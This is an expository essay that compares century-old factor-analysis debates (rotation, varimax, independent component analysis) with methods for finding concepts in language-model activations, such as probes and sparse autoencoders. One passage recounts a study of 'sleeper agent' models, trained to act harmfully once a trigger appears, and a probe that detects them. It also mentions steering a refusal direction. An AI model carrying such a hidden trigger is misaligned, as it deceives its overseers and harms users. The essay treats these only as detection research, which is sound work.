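# What a Century of Factor Analysis Disputes Teaches About Finding Concepts in Neural Network Activations

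## Factor analysis, activations and how the two line up

Factor analysis is a family of statistical methods that account for the correlations among many observed variables using a few unobserved ones, called factors. Psychologists developed it in the early twentieth century to study scores on mental tests, and they have argued about what its results mean ever since. Researchers who study the internals of language models now use closely related algebra. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which these researchers search for patterns that represent truth, honesty or a goal. In both fields, the calculation yields an unlabeled axis, and the researcher has to decide what it measures.

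Suppose a researcher feeds a model several thousand simple statements, half of them true, and finds a direction in the activations that separates the true ones from the false. The direction may be how the model represents truth, or it may reflect something that merely went along with truth in those statements, such as their wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tests the wording explanation on truth directions that Marks and Tegmark reported in 2023. A classifier given only the words, and trained on statements about cities and their negations, scored no better than guessing (0.50) on negated statements about Spanish–English translation. The published classifiers, which used the activations of two of Meta's Llama-2 models, scored 0.96 and 0.99.

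So wording does not explain that result, but other confusions are harder to spot. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes classifiers that separated true from false almost perfectly on the simplest factual statements, using activations from as early as the fourth layer of the network. The paper also tested them on the same kind of statement with a "not" in it, measuring AUROC, the chance that a classifier scores a random true statement above a random false one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The classifiers from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, which means they almost always scored false statements above true ones. Classifiers from the middle layers did not have this problem. A researcher who worked at layer 6 and never tried a negation would have wrongly concluded that the classifier detected truth in general.

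### The common factor model

Psychologists have faced this kind of decision since 1904, when Charles Spearman's *General Intelligence* reported the correlations among pupils' results in four subjects at a preparatory school. A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. The first three columns of numbers below show Spearman's six correlations, and the last two give a one-factor description of them.

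| | French | English | Mathematics | Loading | Unique variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| French | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| English | | | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| Mathematics | | | | 0.77 | 0.41 |

When each subject's results are rescaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, the model treats a pupil's mathematics result as 0.77x + e. Here x is the pupil's *factor score*, the pupil's value on the unobserved factor, and 0.77 is the *loading*, the weight of the factor in mathematics. The remainder e is the part of the result that mathematics doesn't share with the other subjects. A pupil one standard deviation above average on the factor should score 0.77 in mathematics; if the actual result is 0.30, then e is −0.47. The variance of e across pupils is the *unique variance*. It includes both chance error in the examination and ability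 specific to the subject, which the analysis cannot separate.

With p observed variables and m factors the same idea takes the form

y = Fx + e

where y holds the p observed scores of one person, x holds the m factor scores, and F is a table of loadings with p rows and m columns. This is the notation of the psychometrician James Steiger, in *Factor Analysis in the 1980's and the 1990's* (1994). The analyst assumes that the entries of e correlate neither with the factors nor with one another. The data enter through the *covariance matrix* Σ, a p-by-p table with the variance of each variable on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair elsewhere; for rescaled variables the covariances are simply the correlations. Multiplying out y = Fx + e and averaging over people makes the cross terms vanish, which leaves

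Σ = FPFᵀ + U

where P holds the correlations among the factors and U is a diagonal table of unique variances. All the correlation between different variables therefore has to come from the factors.

With one factor, the predicted correlation between two subjects is the product of their loadings. For classics and French that is 0.95 × 0.86 = 0.82, against an observed 0.83, and the other five predictions are also within about 0.03 of the observed values. This is a real but modest success, since four loadings had to reproduce six correlations and could have failed to. A quick check doesn't need the loadings. If one factor suffices, multiplying the classics–French correlation by the English–mathematics correlation must give the same number as either of the other two ways of pairing the four subjects. The three products are 0.53, 0.52 and 0.47, so the condition roughly holds. Spearman's own figures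 for the four subjects were higher than those in the table (0.99, 0.92, 0.90 and 0.86) because he first corrected for measurement error.

A factor "accounts for" a correlation between two variables if the correlation disappears when the factor is held constant. Steiger imagines records of every house fire in Canada over five years. The number of fire engines sent would correlate strongly with the damage done, but nobody would conclude that fire engines cause damage. The correlation would disappear among fires of the same size. A common factor plays the same role as fire size, except that nobody has observed it. A good fit to the school results does not show whether such a factor exists.

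Many people confuse factor analysis with principal component analysis (PCA), which produces similar-looking tables. A principal component is a weighted sum of the observed variables, chosen to capture as much of their total variance as possible, so anyone with the data can compute it exactly. A common factor is not such a sum, and according to the manual for the statistics package SAS, even an analyst with measurements on the whole population could only estimate people's factor scores. PCA also does not model unique variance separately, and its residuals are generally still correlated.

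For Spearman's four subjects, the first principal component has loadings of 0.94, 0.90, 0.87 and 0.84 and covers 79 per cent of the total variance, while the single factor covers 72 per cent. But the component implies a correlation of 0.78 between French and English, well above the observed 0.67, while the factor model implies 0.70. Adachi and Trendafilov (2018), in *Some Inequalities Contrasting Principal Component and Factor Analyses Solutions*, proved the general result that factor analysis fits the same data better, while PCA extracts more common "information".

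### From one factor to a tested structure

Spearman concluded from his table that whenever two intellectual activities are reasonably unlike, their correlation comes entirely from a shared general function, and whatever remains is specific to each activity. He also recorded a case where this did not hold. What two Latin exercises had in common correlated only 0.86 with what two French exercises had in common, so the exercises in each language shared something beyond the general function.

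The American psychologist L. L. Thurstone designed his method for cases like that one. In *The Vectors of Mind*, Thurstone (1934) removed the restriction to a single common factor, so that researchers determined the number of factors from the data in each study. Spearman's method became the special case with one factor. Thurstone also applied his method beyond intelligence. In one study he gave 1,300 raters a list of sixty adjectives, asked each to underline the ones that described someone they knew well, and reduced the list to five factors. With more than one factor, infinitely many different tables of loadings reproduce the same correlations equally well. To choose among them, Thurstone proposed *simple structure*, the rule of favoring axes on which most loadings are close to zero.

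For some decades, analysts usually extracted factors first and interpreted them afterwards. If they expected a particular pattern, they could only rotate the axes towards it and see how close they came. *A General Approach to Confirmatory Maximum Likelihood Factor Analysis* (Jöreskog, 1969) presents a procedure that lets the analyst fix any chosen parameters beforehand, estimate the rest, and test the fit of the whole model. An analyst who thinks vocabulary tests draw only on verbal ability, and arithmetic tests only on numerical ability, sets the other loadings to zero before estimating the rest. If the stated structure is right and the sample is large, the measure of misfit follows a chi-square distribution, so a large misfit counts against the hypothesis. Statisticians call this *confirmatory* factor analysis and the older practice *exploratory*. Most current work on directions in language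 models is closer to exploratory analysis, though a few studies state a structure and then test it.

### Activations and directions

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Modern models represent each token as a vector of numbers and pass it through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention module adds information from other tokens, and a second module adds a transformation of what is already at that position. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, calls this running total the *residual stream*. The vector at a given layer is the token's *activation*, written h, and it has d coordinates. In Llama-2-13B, one of the models used for the truth directions above, d is 5,120.

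Early work hoped to read the coordinates one at a time. This mostly failed, because a single coordinate often responds to several unrelated concepts. The favoured alternative is that a concept corresponds to a *direction*, a particular mixture of many coordinates. On the strong form of this view an activation is approximately a sum

h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

in which each φ is a fixed direction and each α is the strength of the corresponding concept for the current input. Set this beside y = Fx + e and the resemblance is plain: the φs stand where the columns of loadings stood, and the αs stand where the factor scores stood. Moran and Aragam (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, make the same comparison for learned representations in general and treat them as analogous to the latent factors of factor analysis.

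Barez and colleagues call this view a useful approximation and list counterexamples, including concepts that spread over curved surfaces or over several interacting subspaces. The weaker claim that *some* concepts have directions has much better support.

### Three ways of finding a direction

The simplest method is the *difference of means*. Average the activations over true statements, average them over false ones, and subtract:

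v = mean(h | true) − mean(h | false)

The score of a new statement is the inner product of v with its activation, found by multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. Papers on truth directions often call this method "mass-mean". It can work very well. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), whose experiment Barez and colleagues recount, studied "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears and then to do something harmful. They built a detector from contrasting answers, "yes" and "no", to a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous. None of the examples contained the trigger or the harmful behaviour, yet the detector told triggered inputs from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 0.99. According to MacDiarmid and colleagues, the two groups of activations lay so far apart that many directions would have separated them, which means a direction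 can be an excellent detector without being special.

A *probe* is a classifier trained on labelled activations. A linear probe computes w·h + b from an activation vector h and converts the result into a prediction. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b to minimise errors on the labelled examples. Alain and Bengio introduced the linear probe on image-recognition networks, according to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), and Azaria and Mitchell applied it to the truthfulness of language models in 2023. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compares four kinds of probe across several models and several sets of true and false statements, using 80 per cent of the data for training and the rest for testing. Two standard linear probes, logistic regression and the linear support vector machine, were the most accurate. Difference of means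 was less accurate but still reasonable. A small neural network did worse than the linear probes, which is some evidence that the separation between true and false statements is linear.

Both methods need labels. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) does without them. It learns a dictionary of directions, several times more numerous than the coordinates of h, and rebuilds each activation from the few entries that suit it. In outline:

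1. An encoder turns the activation h into a long list z of strengths, one per dictionary entry.
2. A decoder multiplies each entry's direction by its strength and adds up the results to give a reconstruction of h.
3. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values in z.

The penalty pushes most of the strengths to zero. Designers usually fix the length of every direction at one. Otherwise, the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking all its strengths and lengthening its directions to match, without becoming any sparser. One dictionary entry with its strengths is called a *latent*. To name a latent, a person or another language model collects the texts on which it is strongest and looks for what they share. Psychologists name factors in much the same way, by looking at the tests with the highest loadings, and the SAS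 manual calls that step subjective.

Researchers applied older label-free methods to neural networks before they used SAEs. Jeffrey Elman applied PCA to the hidden states of a small recurrent network in 1991. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) uses a related method, pairing true statements with minimally altered false ones and taking the leading axis of the differences between their activations. Finding this axis requires no labels, but determining which end is "true" requires other information.

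When good labels exist, methods that use them tend to detect concepts better than methods that don't. Barez and colleagues cite benchmarks on which simple probes beat SAEs at detecting a given concept and on which PCA did worse than most other methods. They argue that PCA did poorly because much of what matters in an activation depends on context and accounts for little of the overall variance. But a probe can only find what its maker thought to label, so researchers still rely on SAEs and their variants to search for unsuspected concepts.

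### What corresponds to what

| Test scores | Activations |
|---|---|
| Person | Input (one token in one text) |
| Test | Coordinate of the activation vector |
| One person's scores, y | One input's activation, h |
| Factor | Concept that a direction supposedly stands for |
| Column of loadings in F | Direction |
| Factor score | Strength of the direction, or of an SAE latent, for that input |
| Unique part, e | What the chosen directions leave unexplained |
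| Number of factors, m | Number of directions, or size of the SAE dictionary |

The match is loosest for trained probes, whose weights are used to compute a score and need not resemble a column of loadings. The factor model also assumes that the entries of the unique part are uncorrelated, whereas what remains of a network's activations after accounting for a few directions is everything else the model has represented at that point, which usually has plenty of structure.

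### Where the two situations differ

A factor analyst always wants fewer factors than tests, because otherwise the factors simplify nothing. A network, however, may hold more features than its activations have coordinates. The features' directions then cannot all be at right angles, but they can be nearly so, with some interference between concepts. Researchers call this *superposition*. Barez and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis, because coordinates can respond to several concepts even when features do not outnumber coordinates, and dictionary methods can find interpretable features where there is no superposition. If superposition does hold, the covariance matrix that factor analysts traditionally use is not enough. For d coordinates, it describes at most d independent axes of variation, so it cannot by itself separate more than d features. SAEs rely on the assumption of sparsity to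 separate more.

Labels, by contrast, make the problem easier. Spearman could not start with pupils already labelled as high or low in general intelligence, because general intelligence was the thing in question. A researcher studying activations can write a thousand statements about capital cities and know which are true. She can use those labels to find a direction without having to choose among equally good sets of axes. The direction may not follow truth outside her examples, as the negated statements showed. Labels help less with "honesty" or "goal", because they rest on somebody's judgement about what the model was doing.

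Spearman spent much of his effort on measurement error. He illustrated his correction for it with target practice, in which a man and a woman each shot repeatedly at a series of numbered bands. The man's hits correlated 0.52 with the woman's, but the man's separate rounds correlated only 0.74 with each other and the woman's only 0.36. Dividing 0.52 by the square root of 0.74 × 0.36 gives about 1.00, which is the right answer because both had aimed at the same bands. Activations need no such correction, because the researcher reads every coordinate directly and the same input gives the same numbers again, apart from rounding. The choice of inputs still introduces error, because directions computed from different sets of statements will differ somewhat.

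The largest difference is that a researcher can alter a network and run it again, whereas a psychologist cannot raise a pupil's general intelligence by a set amount and then reverse the change. The researcher can add a multiple of a direction to the activations, which is called *steering*, and watch how the output changes. She can also subtract the part of every activation that lies along the direction to see what the model can no longer do, or copy that part from one input into another. Arditi and colleagues (2024) steered models towards and away from refusing requests along a single difference-of-means direction. Moran and Aragam treat interventions formally as one way to identify latent variables that observations alone leave undetermined.

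This partly answers the researcher with the truth direction. A probe's accuracy shows only that information is present in the activations, and the model may never use it. If steering along the direction changes which statements the model endorses, the direction has some causal influence. But a push along one direction can disturb several features at once and change the model's answers by an unintended route. And if removing the direction changes nothing, the model may have the same information somewhere else.

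## Rotation: why the data alone do not choose the axes

With a single factor, an analyst can choose only which end of the axis to call positive. With two or more, the analyst can rotate the axes without changing how well they fit the data, so Spearman's and Thurstone's followers could report different abilities from the same test scores.

### Two descriptions of the same four tests

Take factors that are uncorrelated with one another, so that Σ = FFᵀ + U. A *rotation* replaces the loadings F by FQ, where Q is an orthogonal matrix: a square table for which QQᵀ is the identity, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then

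(FQ)(FQ)ᵀ = FQQᵀFᵀ = FFᵀ

With the same unique variances, the rotated loadings predict the same covariances as the original loadings. Each person's factor scores change from x to Qᵀx, but their predicted test results stay the same because (FQ)(Qᵀx) = Fx. Testing more pupils would not help to choose between the two tables of loadings, because both predict the same correlations.

Suppose pupils take two verbal tests and two mathematical ones. All four tests have a loading of 0.7 on a general factor. On a second factor, the verbal tests have loadings of +0.3 and the mathematical tests have loadings of −0.3. Two tests of the same kind then correlate 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, and two tests of different kinds correlate 0.7 × 0.7 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.40.

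Turning the axes by 45 degrees changes the loadings of a verbal test to (0.7 + 0.3)/√2 = 0.71 and (0.7 − 0.3)/√2 = 0.28, and those of a mathematical test to 0.28 and 0.71. The new axes look like a verbal factor and a mathematical factor. But two tests of the same kind still have a correlation of 0.71² + 0.28² = 0.58, and a verbal and a mathematical test still have a correlation of 2 × 0.71 × 0.28 = 0.40.

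The two descriptions differ in what they imply about a pupil. Consider a girl who is one standard deviation above average on both the general factor and the other factor. Her expected scores are 1.0 on the verbal tests and 0.4 on the mathematical ones. After the rotation, she scores 1.41 on the verbal factor and 0 on the mathematical factor. Her expected test scores are the same under both descriptions, but in the first she is an able pupil with a verbal leaning, and in the second she is a very strong reader with average mathematical ability.

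Spearman's side interpreted tables like this as evidence of a general ability, with whatever was left over as a correction, while Thurstone's side saw several distinct abilities. Thurstone's *Multiple Factor Analysis* (1931) represents each test as a point on a sphere, with the correlation between two tests equal to the cosine of the angle between them. Rotating the axes does not change these angles, so the position of the axes is "arbitrary and not at all given by the intercorrelations". At that time, Thurstone ran the first axis through the centre of gravity of a group of positively correlated tests, which gives the general factor for the four tests here. He left other ways of placing the axes to a later paper.

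### Simple structure and varimax

Thurstone's eventual answer was *simple structure*. His 1947 book lists five conditions for it, which Rohe and Zeng reprint in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (2020). Every test should have a zero loading on at least one factor, and every factor should have its own set of tests with zero loadings. For every pair of factors, several tests should load on one and not the other, few should load on both, and, when there are four or more factors, many should load on neither. In a plot of the loadings on two such factors, most points lie near the origin or along two "radial streaks". Thurstone rotated the axes by hand until they lay along the streaks, and he never interpreted a result without looking at the plots.

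The psychologist Henry Kaiser had little patience with this. A commentary on the website of the journal Psychometrika quotes his view that subjective graphical rotation was, scientifically, "nonsense". Kaiser (1958), in *The Varimax Criterion for Analytic Rotation in Factor Analysis*, put a formula in its place. For p tests, with fᵢⱼ the loading of test i on factor j, *varimax* is the rotation that maximises

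V = Σⱼ [ (1/p) Σᵢ fᵢⱼ⁴ − ((1/p) Σᵢ fᵢⱼ²)² ]

The expression in square brackets is the variance of the squared loadings on one factor. It is large when a factor has some big loadings and some tiny ones. In the four-test example, the general factor has four squared loadings of 0.49 and the other factor has four of 0.09, so V is 0, its minimum. The verbal and mathematical factors each have squared loadings of 0.50, 0.50, 0.08 and 0.08, so V is 0.088, its maximum over all rotation angles.

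The varimax result therefore agrees with Thurstone, but it would have done so almost regardless of the data. If the ±0.3 loadings are changed to ±0.05, tests of the same kind correlate 0.493 and tests of different kinds 0.488, which is about as close to a single general factor as real data are likely to come. Varimax still turns the axes by 45 degrees and gives two "abilities", with each test loading 0.53 on one and 0.46 on the other.

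An older formula, *quartimax*, maximises the sum of the fourth powers of the loadings. Kiers (2016), in slides on Kaiser's paper, recounts Kaiser's complaint that quartimax "will often give a general factor" because it simplifies the description of each test and ignores the factors. For the four tests, quartimax gives verbal and mathematical factors when the loadings on the non-general factor are ±0.30, but gives the general factor when they are ±0.28. Researchers have not agreed that Kaiser's alternative is better. *Algebraic Approach for Orthomax Rotations* (2025) reports simulations in which quartimax gave the more interpretable factors.

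Kaiser thought tidiness was secondary to his ultimate criterion, *factorial invariance*, which means that the factors should stay the same when an analyst adds or removes tests. He proved that varimax has this property for two clusters of tests, after rescaling each test's loadings so that tests with more shared variance do not dominate. Kiers points out that the proof does not extend to more than two factors. According to the Psychometrika commentary, the proof would work equally well for a method that *minimised* V. In the four-test example, minimising V gives the general factor, so invariance gives no basis for choosing between Spearman and Thurstone there either.

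### Letting the factors correlate

Varimax keeps the factors uncorrelated, which is an implausible requirement for verbal and mathematical ability. *Oblique* rotation drops this requirement. The analyst may replace F with any invertible mixture of its columns, as long as the table of factor correlations P changes so that FPFᵀ stays the same. A common method, promax, uses the varimax loadings to build a simpler target table, then looks for an oblique rotation close to that target (*Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* (2026)).

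For the four tests, an oblique rotation can reach perfect simple structure, in which each test loads on only one factor. Each test loads 0.76 on its own factor and 0 on the other, and the two factors correlate 0.40/0.58 = 0.69. Liu, Wallin and colleagues (2025), in *Rotation to Sparse Loadings Using Lp Losses and Related Inference Problems*, prove that minimising the sum of the absolute loadings finds such a solution whenever one exists. The solution is unique apart from the order and signs of the factors.

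If the factors must stay uncorrelated, however, the same rule gives yet another solution. The table shows each test's loadings on the two factors for four solutions that fit the correlations equally well.

| | General factor and contrast | Verbal and mathematical | Shared and mathematics-only | Correlated verbal and mathematical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal tests | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.71, 0.28 | 0.76, 0 | 0.76, 0 |
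| Mathematical tests | 0.70, −0.30 | 0.28, 0.71 | 0.53, 0.55 | 0, 0.76 |
| Correlation between factors | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| A rule that gives it | First axis through the centre of the tests | Varimax | Smallest sum of absolute loadings, factors uncorrelated | Smallest sum of absolute loadings, factors free to correlate |

A solution with a shared factor and a verbal-only factor fits the data exactly as well as the one with a shared factor and a mathematics-only factor. The correlated solution does not rule out Spearman's general ability, because the 0.69 correlation between verbal and mathematical ability still needs an explanation, and a general ability that influences both is an obvious candidate.

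The standard objection to all these rules is that the real structure need not be simple. A word problem in arithmetic takes both reading and calculation, and a rule that pushes one of its loadings towards zero will describe it badly. In a 1956 paper on the statistics of factor analysis, Anderson and Rubin called most conditions for fixing the loadings "more or less arbitrary" (quoted in Bing, He and colleagues, 2025, *Optimal vintage factor analysis with deflation varimax*). The statistician Cosma Shalizi asked in lecture notes from 2009 "how on Earth" we can interpret factors if we can rotate them freely.

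### What the correlations leave out

The derivation used only covariances, but test scores contain more information than that. The shape of the factors' distribution determines whether the extra information helps choose the axes.

If the factors are Gaussian (bell-shaped), the data do not determine the axes. Many people's scores on two uncorrelated Gaussian factors of equal variance form a round cloud when plotted. Its density depends only on the distance from the centre, so it looks the same however the axes are rotated. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, also give a counting argument. Means and covariances determine a Gaussian distribution completely. Mixing n factors into n observed variables takes n² numbers, but there are only about n²/2 distinct covariances to work them out from.

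The physicist James Clerk Maxwell showed in 1860 that, among distributions of *independent* variables, only the Gaussian looks the same after every rotation. Independence is a stronger condition than zero correlation, because it means that knowing one factor score gives no information about the others. If the factors are independent and not Gaussian, the cloud has a visible orientation, and the analyst can in principle recover the axes.

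Kurtosis, the average fourth power of a variable after rescaling to mean 0 and variance 1, illustrates this. A Gaussian variable has kurtosis 3, and variables with heavier tails, which take extreme values more often, generally have higher kurtosis. Suppose two independent factors both have kurtosis 9. An axis halfway between them measures (x₁ + x₂)/√2, and expanding the fourth power gives a kurtosis of (9 + 9 + 6)/4 = 6. The mixture is closer to Gaussian than either factor, as the central limit theorem would suggest. An analyst can therefore look for the axes along which the data are least Gaussian. If both factors had kurtosis 3, every mixture would too, so kurtosis could not identify the axes.

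*Independent component analysis* (ICA) works on this principle. Its basic noise-free model is y = As, where s holds independent non-Gaussian components and A is an invertible matrix. Darmois and Skitovich proved the underlying mathematics in the 1950s, and in 1994 Comon set out the modern result that the data determine A except for the order, sign and scale of the components. Engineers use ICA to separate signals mixed together in recordings. They often run PCA first, and Hyvärinen and colleagues note that ICA then amounts to a factor rotation.

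ICA also works on the activations of language models, although researchers have used it much less than sparse autoencoders. *ICA Lens* (2026) develops it as a lighter alternative to them. Conventional ICA finds no more components than the activation vector has coordinates, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives this limit as a reason to use sparse autoencoders, which have their own sparsity rule.

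### Varimax as an estimator

Kaiser derived his formula without assuming anything about how people's abilities are distributed. Rohe and Zeng (2023), in the published version of *Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference*, show that varimax estimates the true axes under conditions close to those of ICA. They run PCA on a large table of data and then apply varimax to the component scores, which have one row per person or document. The average squared score in each column is the same at every angle, so the second term of V is constant. Maximising V therefore means maximising a sum of fourth powers, which is equivalent to maximising total kurtosis. In the example above, total kurtosis is 18 for the two true axes and 12 for the axes halfway between them.

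The theorem assumes that the rows are independent draws from the same distribution, that the factor scores within a row are independent of one another, and that every factor has a kurtosis above 3. It also places technical limits on the tails of the factors and the noise. Under these conditions, the estimated scores converge on the true ones, apart from order and sign, as the table gains rows and columns, even if the data are noisy and mostly zeros. An analyst can also apply the method to the loadings, as Kaiser did, but then the loadings have to satisfy the same assumptions across many tests, and four are far too few.

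Rohe and Zeng also give a geometric picture. Take one data point at distance 1 from the origin, with coordinates x₁ and x₂. Since x₁² + x₂² = 1,

x₁⁴ + x₂⁴ = 1 − 2x₁²x₂²

which is largest when one of the coordinates is zero, so the best axes for a single point pass through it. Plot the value of the criterion against the angle of the axes and the curve looks like a flower with four petals, one of them pointing at the data point. With thousands of points, the analyst adds up the flowers. If the points form streaks, the petals reinforce one another along the streaks, and varimax puts the axes there. If the cloud is round, the petals cancel out.

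In data on citations among 22,688 academic journals, the varimax axes corresponded to disciplines. A small number of factors gave broad groups such as medicine, biology and mathematics, and using more factors split mathematics into pure and applied.

Thurstone's streaks are a reasonable test of the assumptions. In their 2020 version, Rohe and Zeng prove that any variable that equals zero with a probability above 5/6 (but below 1) has a kurtosis above 3. So if most people score zero on most factors, the factors have the heavy tails that varimax needs. Thurstone wanted zeros because he thought they made the answer unique, and he complained that an idea he found so plausible met with "a storm of protest from the statisticians". He was closer to being right than they were, provided that the factors are also independent.

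That is a major condition, and the theorem has other limits. In practice, factors that are almost Gaussian are nearly as hard to separate as factors that are exactly Gaussian. Pensky (2023), in *Seconder of the vote of thanks to Rohe & Zeng*, simulated factors with different kurtosis and no noise. At a kurtosis of 9, the average error in the factor scores fell from 0.17 to 0.08 as the number of rows grew from 100 to 500. At 3.25, just above the Gaussian value, it fell only from 0.34 to 0.30.

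When factors have a kurtosis *below* 3, varimax systematically picks the wrong axes. A factor that takes two values equally often has a kurtosis of 1. Mixing two such factors at 45 degrees raises the kurtosis to (1 + 3)/2 = 2, so varimax selects the mixed axes over the true ones. This matters for research on truth directions, because a data set with equal numbers of true and false statements gives truth this distribution. ICA methods that look for departures from the Gaussian in either direction avoid the problem.

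Correlated factors violate the independence assumption. Moran and Aragam describe some progress on them, including a 2020 method that works if each factor's variance exceeds its covariance with any other factor. Computing the rotation is also difficult. Rohe and Zeng's guarantee applies to the rotation with the highest V, and Bing and colleagues note that no existing varimax algorithm is proven to find it. They propose a variant that computes one axis at a time and prove that it recovers the factors, though the factors must still be independent and heavy-tailed.

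### When zeros in the loadings are enough

There is a way to fix the axes from covariances alone, even for Gaussian factors, if the analyst knows which loadings are zero. Sturma, Kranzlmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Matching Criterion for Identifiability in Sparse Factor Analysis*, illustrate it with a well-known textbook data set on population, schooling, employment, services and house values. An earlier analysis had found that population and employment load only on one factor, while services and house values load on that factor and another one. The two factors are uncorrelated, so the factor behind population and employment must account for all the covariance among population, employment and services. This gives

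loading of population = ±√(c(population, employment) × c(population, services) / c(employment, services))

where c stands for covariance. The other loadings on that factor follow by division, and similar formulas give the loadings on the remaining factor. A rotation would now put non-zero numbers where the model requires zeros, so only the signs are left open.

Sparsity does not always achieve this. With uncorrelated factors, each factor must affect at least three observed variables. The four-test example cannot meet that condition with two separate abilities. Four tests also cannot determine the unique variances of an unrestricted two-factor model, and the example held those variances at 0.42 to isolate the problem of rotation. In slides for *Matching-Criterion for Identifiability in Sparse Factor Analysis*, Sturma counts the possible patterns of zeros for up to seven variables and three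 factors. Of the 562 patterns that met a basic condition on where the zeros fall, only 174 determined the loadings up to sign. Anderson and Rubin's 1956 test detects 150 of these, and the matching criterion detects 172.

These results take the zeros as given, but an exploratory analyst has to find them and so must still choose a rotation rule. Chen and Xu (2023), in their *Discussion* of Rohe and Zeng's paper, compared two rules on simulated data with known factor scores. When about half the scores were exactly zero, minimising the sum of absolute values recovered the scores more accurately than varimax. When hardly any were zero but the tails were heavy, varimax was more accurate. The factors were independent with a kurtosis above 3 in both simulations, so varimax's assumptions held each time, and which rule was more accurate depended on how the scores were generated.

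A rotation rule therefore assumes something about the source of the data, and that assumption can be wrong. An analyst can check part of it by plotting the scores and measuring their kurtosis. Thurstone's 1947 book includes a diagram in which the points fill a circle evenly, and he wrote that such a figure "leaves one unconvinced, no matter where the axes are drawn". With data like these, the analyst can still report the space that the factors span, which is the same for every rotation, but has no statistical grounds for naming the individual axes.

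## Whether sparse autoencoders settle the choice of axes

The factor analyst finds a space first and chooses axes within it afterwards. A sparse autoencoder does both in one calculation, because the quantity it minimises depends on the axes. It takes an activation h with d coordinates and computes

z = σ(Eh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

The encoder E has one row per latent, and the decoder D has one column per latent, which gives that latent's direction. The function σ sets most of the strengths to zero. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to reduce the average squared error ‖h − ĥ‖² over many activations.

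SAEs set strengths to zero in different ways. The original SAEs set negative strengths to zero and penalize the sum of the rest. A *TopK* SAE keeps the k largest strengths for each input and sets the others to zero, so it needs no penalty.

Sparsity has the same role in an SAE that simple structure had for Thurstone. Suppose every input contains one of two concepts with a strength of 1, and the concepts' directions are at right angles. An SAE with these two directions can rebuild every activation perfectly using one latent per input. If the SAE's directions are rotated by 45 degrees, they still span the same plane, so a factor analyst's fit would not change. But a single latent can now have a strength of only 0.71 along its direction, and the SAE loses half of the squared length of every activation. If it used both latents, the sum of their absolute strengths would be 1.41 instead of 1.

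Thurstone wanted zeros in the loadings, so that each test would depend on few factors. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead puts the zeros in the factor scores, so that each input involves few concepts. Each latent's direction may still use every coordinate. In this respect, SAEs are closer to varimax applied to scores than to Thurstone's practice.

### A dictionary larger than the space

Rotation replaces a set of axes with the same number of new ones. An SAE usually has many more latents than h has coordinates, which adds another ambiguity. Even someone who knew the right dictionary could not determine the strengths from h alone.

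Three unit vectors spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane add up to zero, so adding the same amount to all three of their strengths doesn't change the activation. For example, strengths of (2, 1, 0) and (3, 2, 1) give the same activation. The sparsest choice without negative strengths is (2, 1, 0), and using an SAE means assuming that this is the true one.

Theory gives some support for that assumption. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, if *k* features are active at once, a single linear map that recovers every combination of them needs a number of coordinates that grows almost as fast as *k*². A method that searches for the sparsest feature strengths separately for each input can do this with a number proportional to *k*, apart from a logarithmic factor. An SAE's encoder is a single linear map followed by a cut-off, so it only approximates that search.

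The search itself has one right answer only if the dictionary is well behaved. The standard condition, called *restricted isometry*, is

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every sparse z and some small δ. It means that any small set of directions must be nearly at right angles. The three directions in the plane fail badly, because z = (1, 1, 1) gives Dz = 0. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that without such a condition two SAEs can share a dictionary, rebuild the activations equally well and still disagree about which latents are active.

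### Training the same SAE twice

A psychometrician who doubted a set of factors would want the analysis repeated on new pupils to see whether the same factors returned. The usual measure of agreement is the cosine of the angle between two columns of loadings. Researchers have given SAEs an easier version of this test, in which they keep the model, the data and the order of the data the same and change only the *seed*, which sets the random numbers from which training starts.

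Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired the latents of two SAEs one to one to maximize total similarity, once by encoder row and once by decoder column. They called a latent shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each. The shared portion was 42 per cent for SAEs with about 33,000 latents on Pythia 160M, a small open model, and only 30 per cent for SAEs with 131,000 latents on Meta's Llama 3 8B. Even when they compared nine SAEs on Pythia 160M, about 35 per cent of the latents in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight.

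Many of the unshared latents looked meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a language model given this description could predict fairly well where the latent would be active. The latent paired with it in the other SAE responded to single characters inside longer words, and the two had a cosine similarity of about 0.10. A researcher who had trained only the second SAE might never have discovered the first latent.

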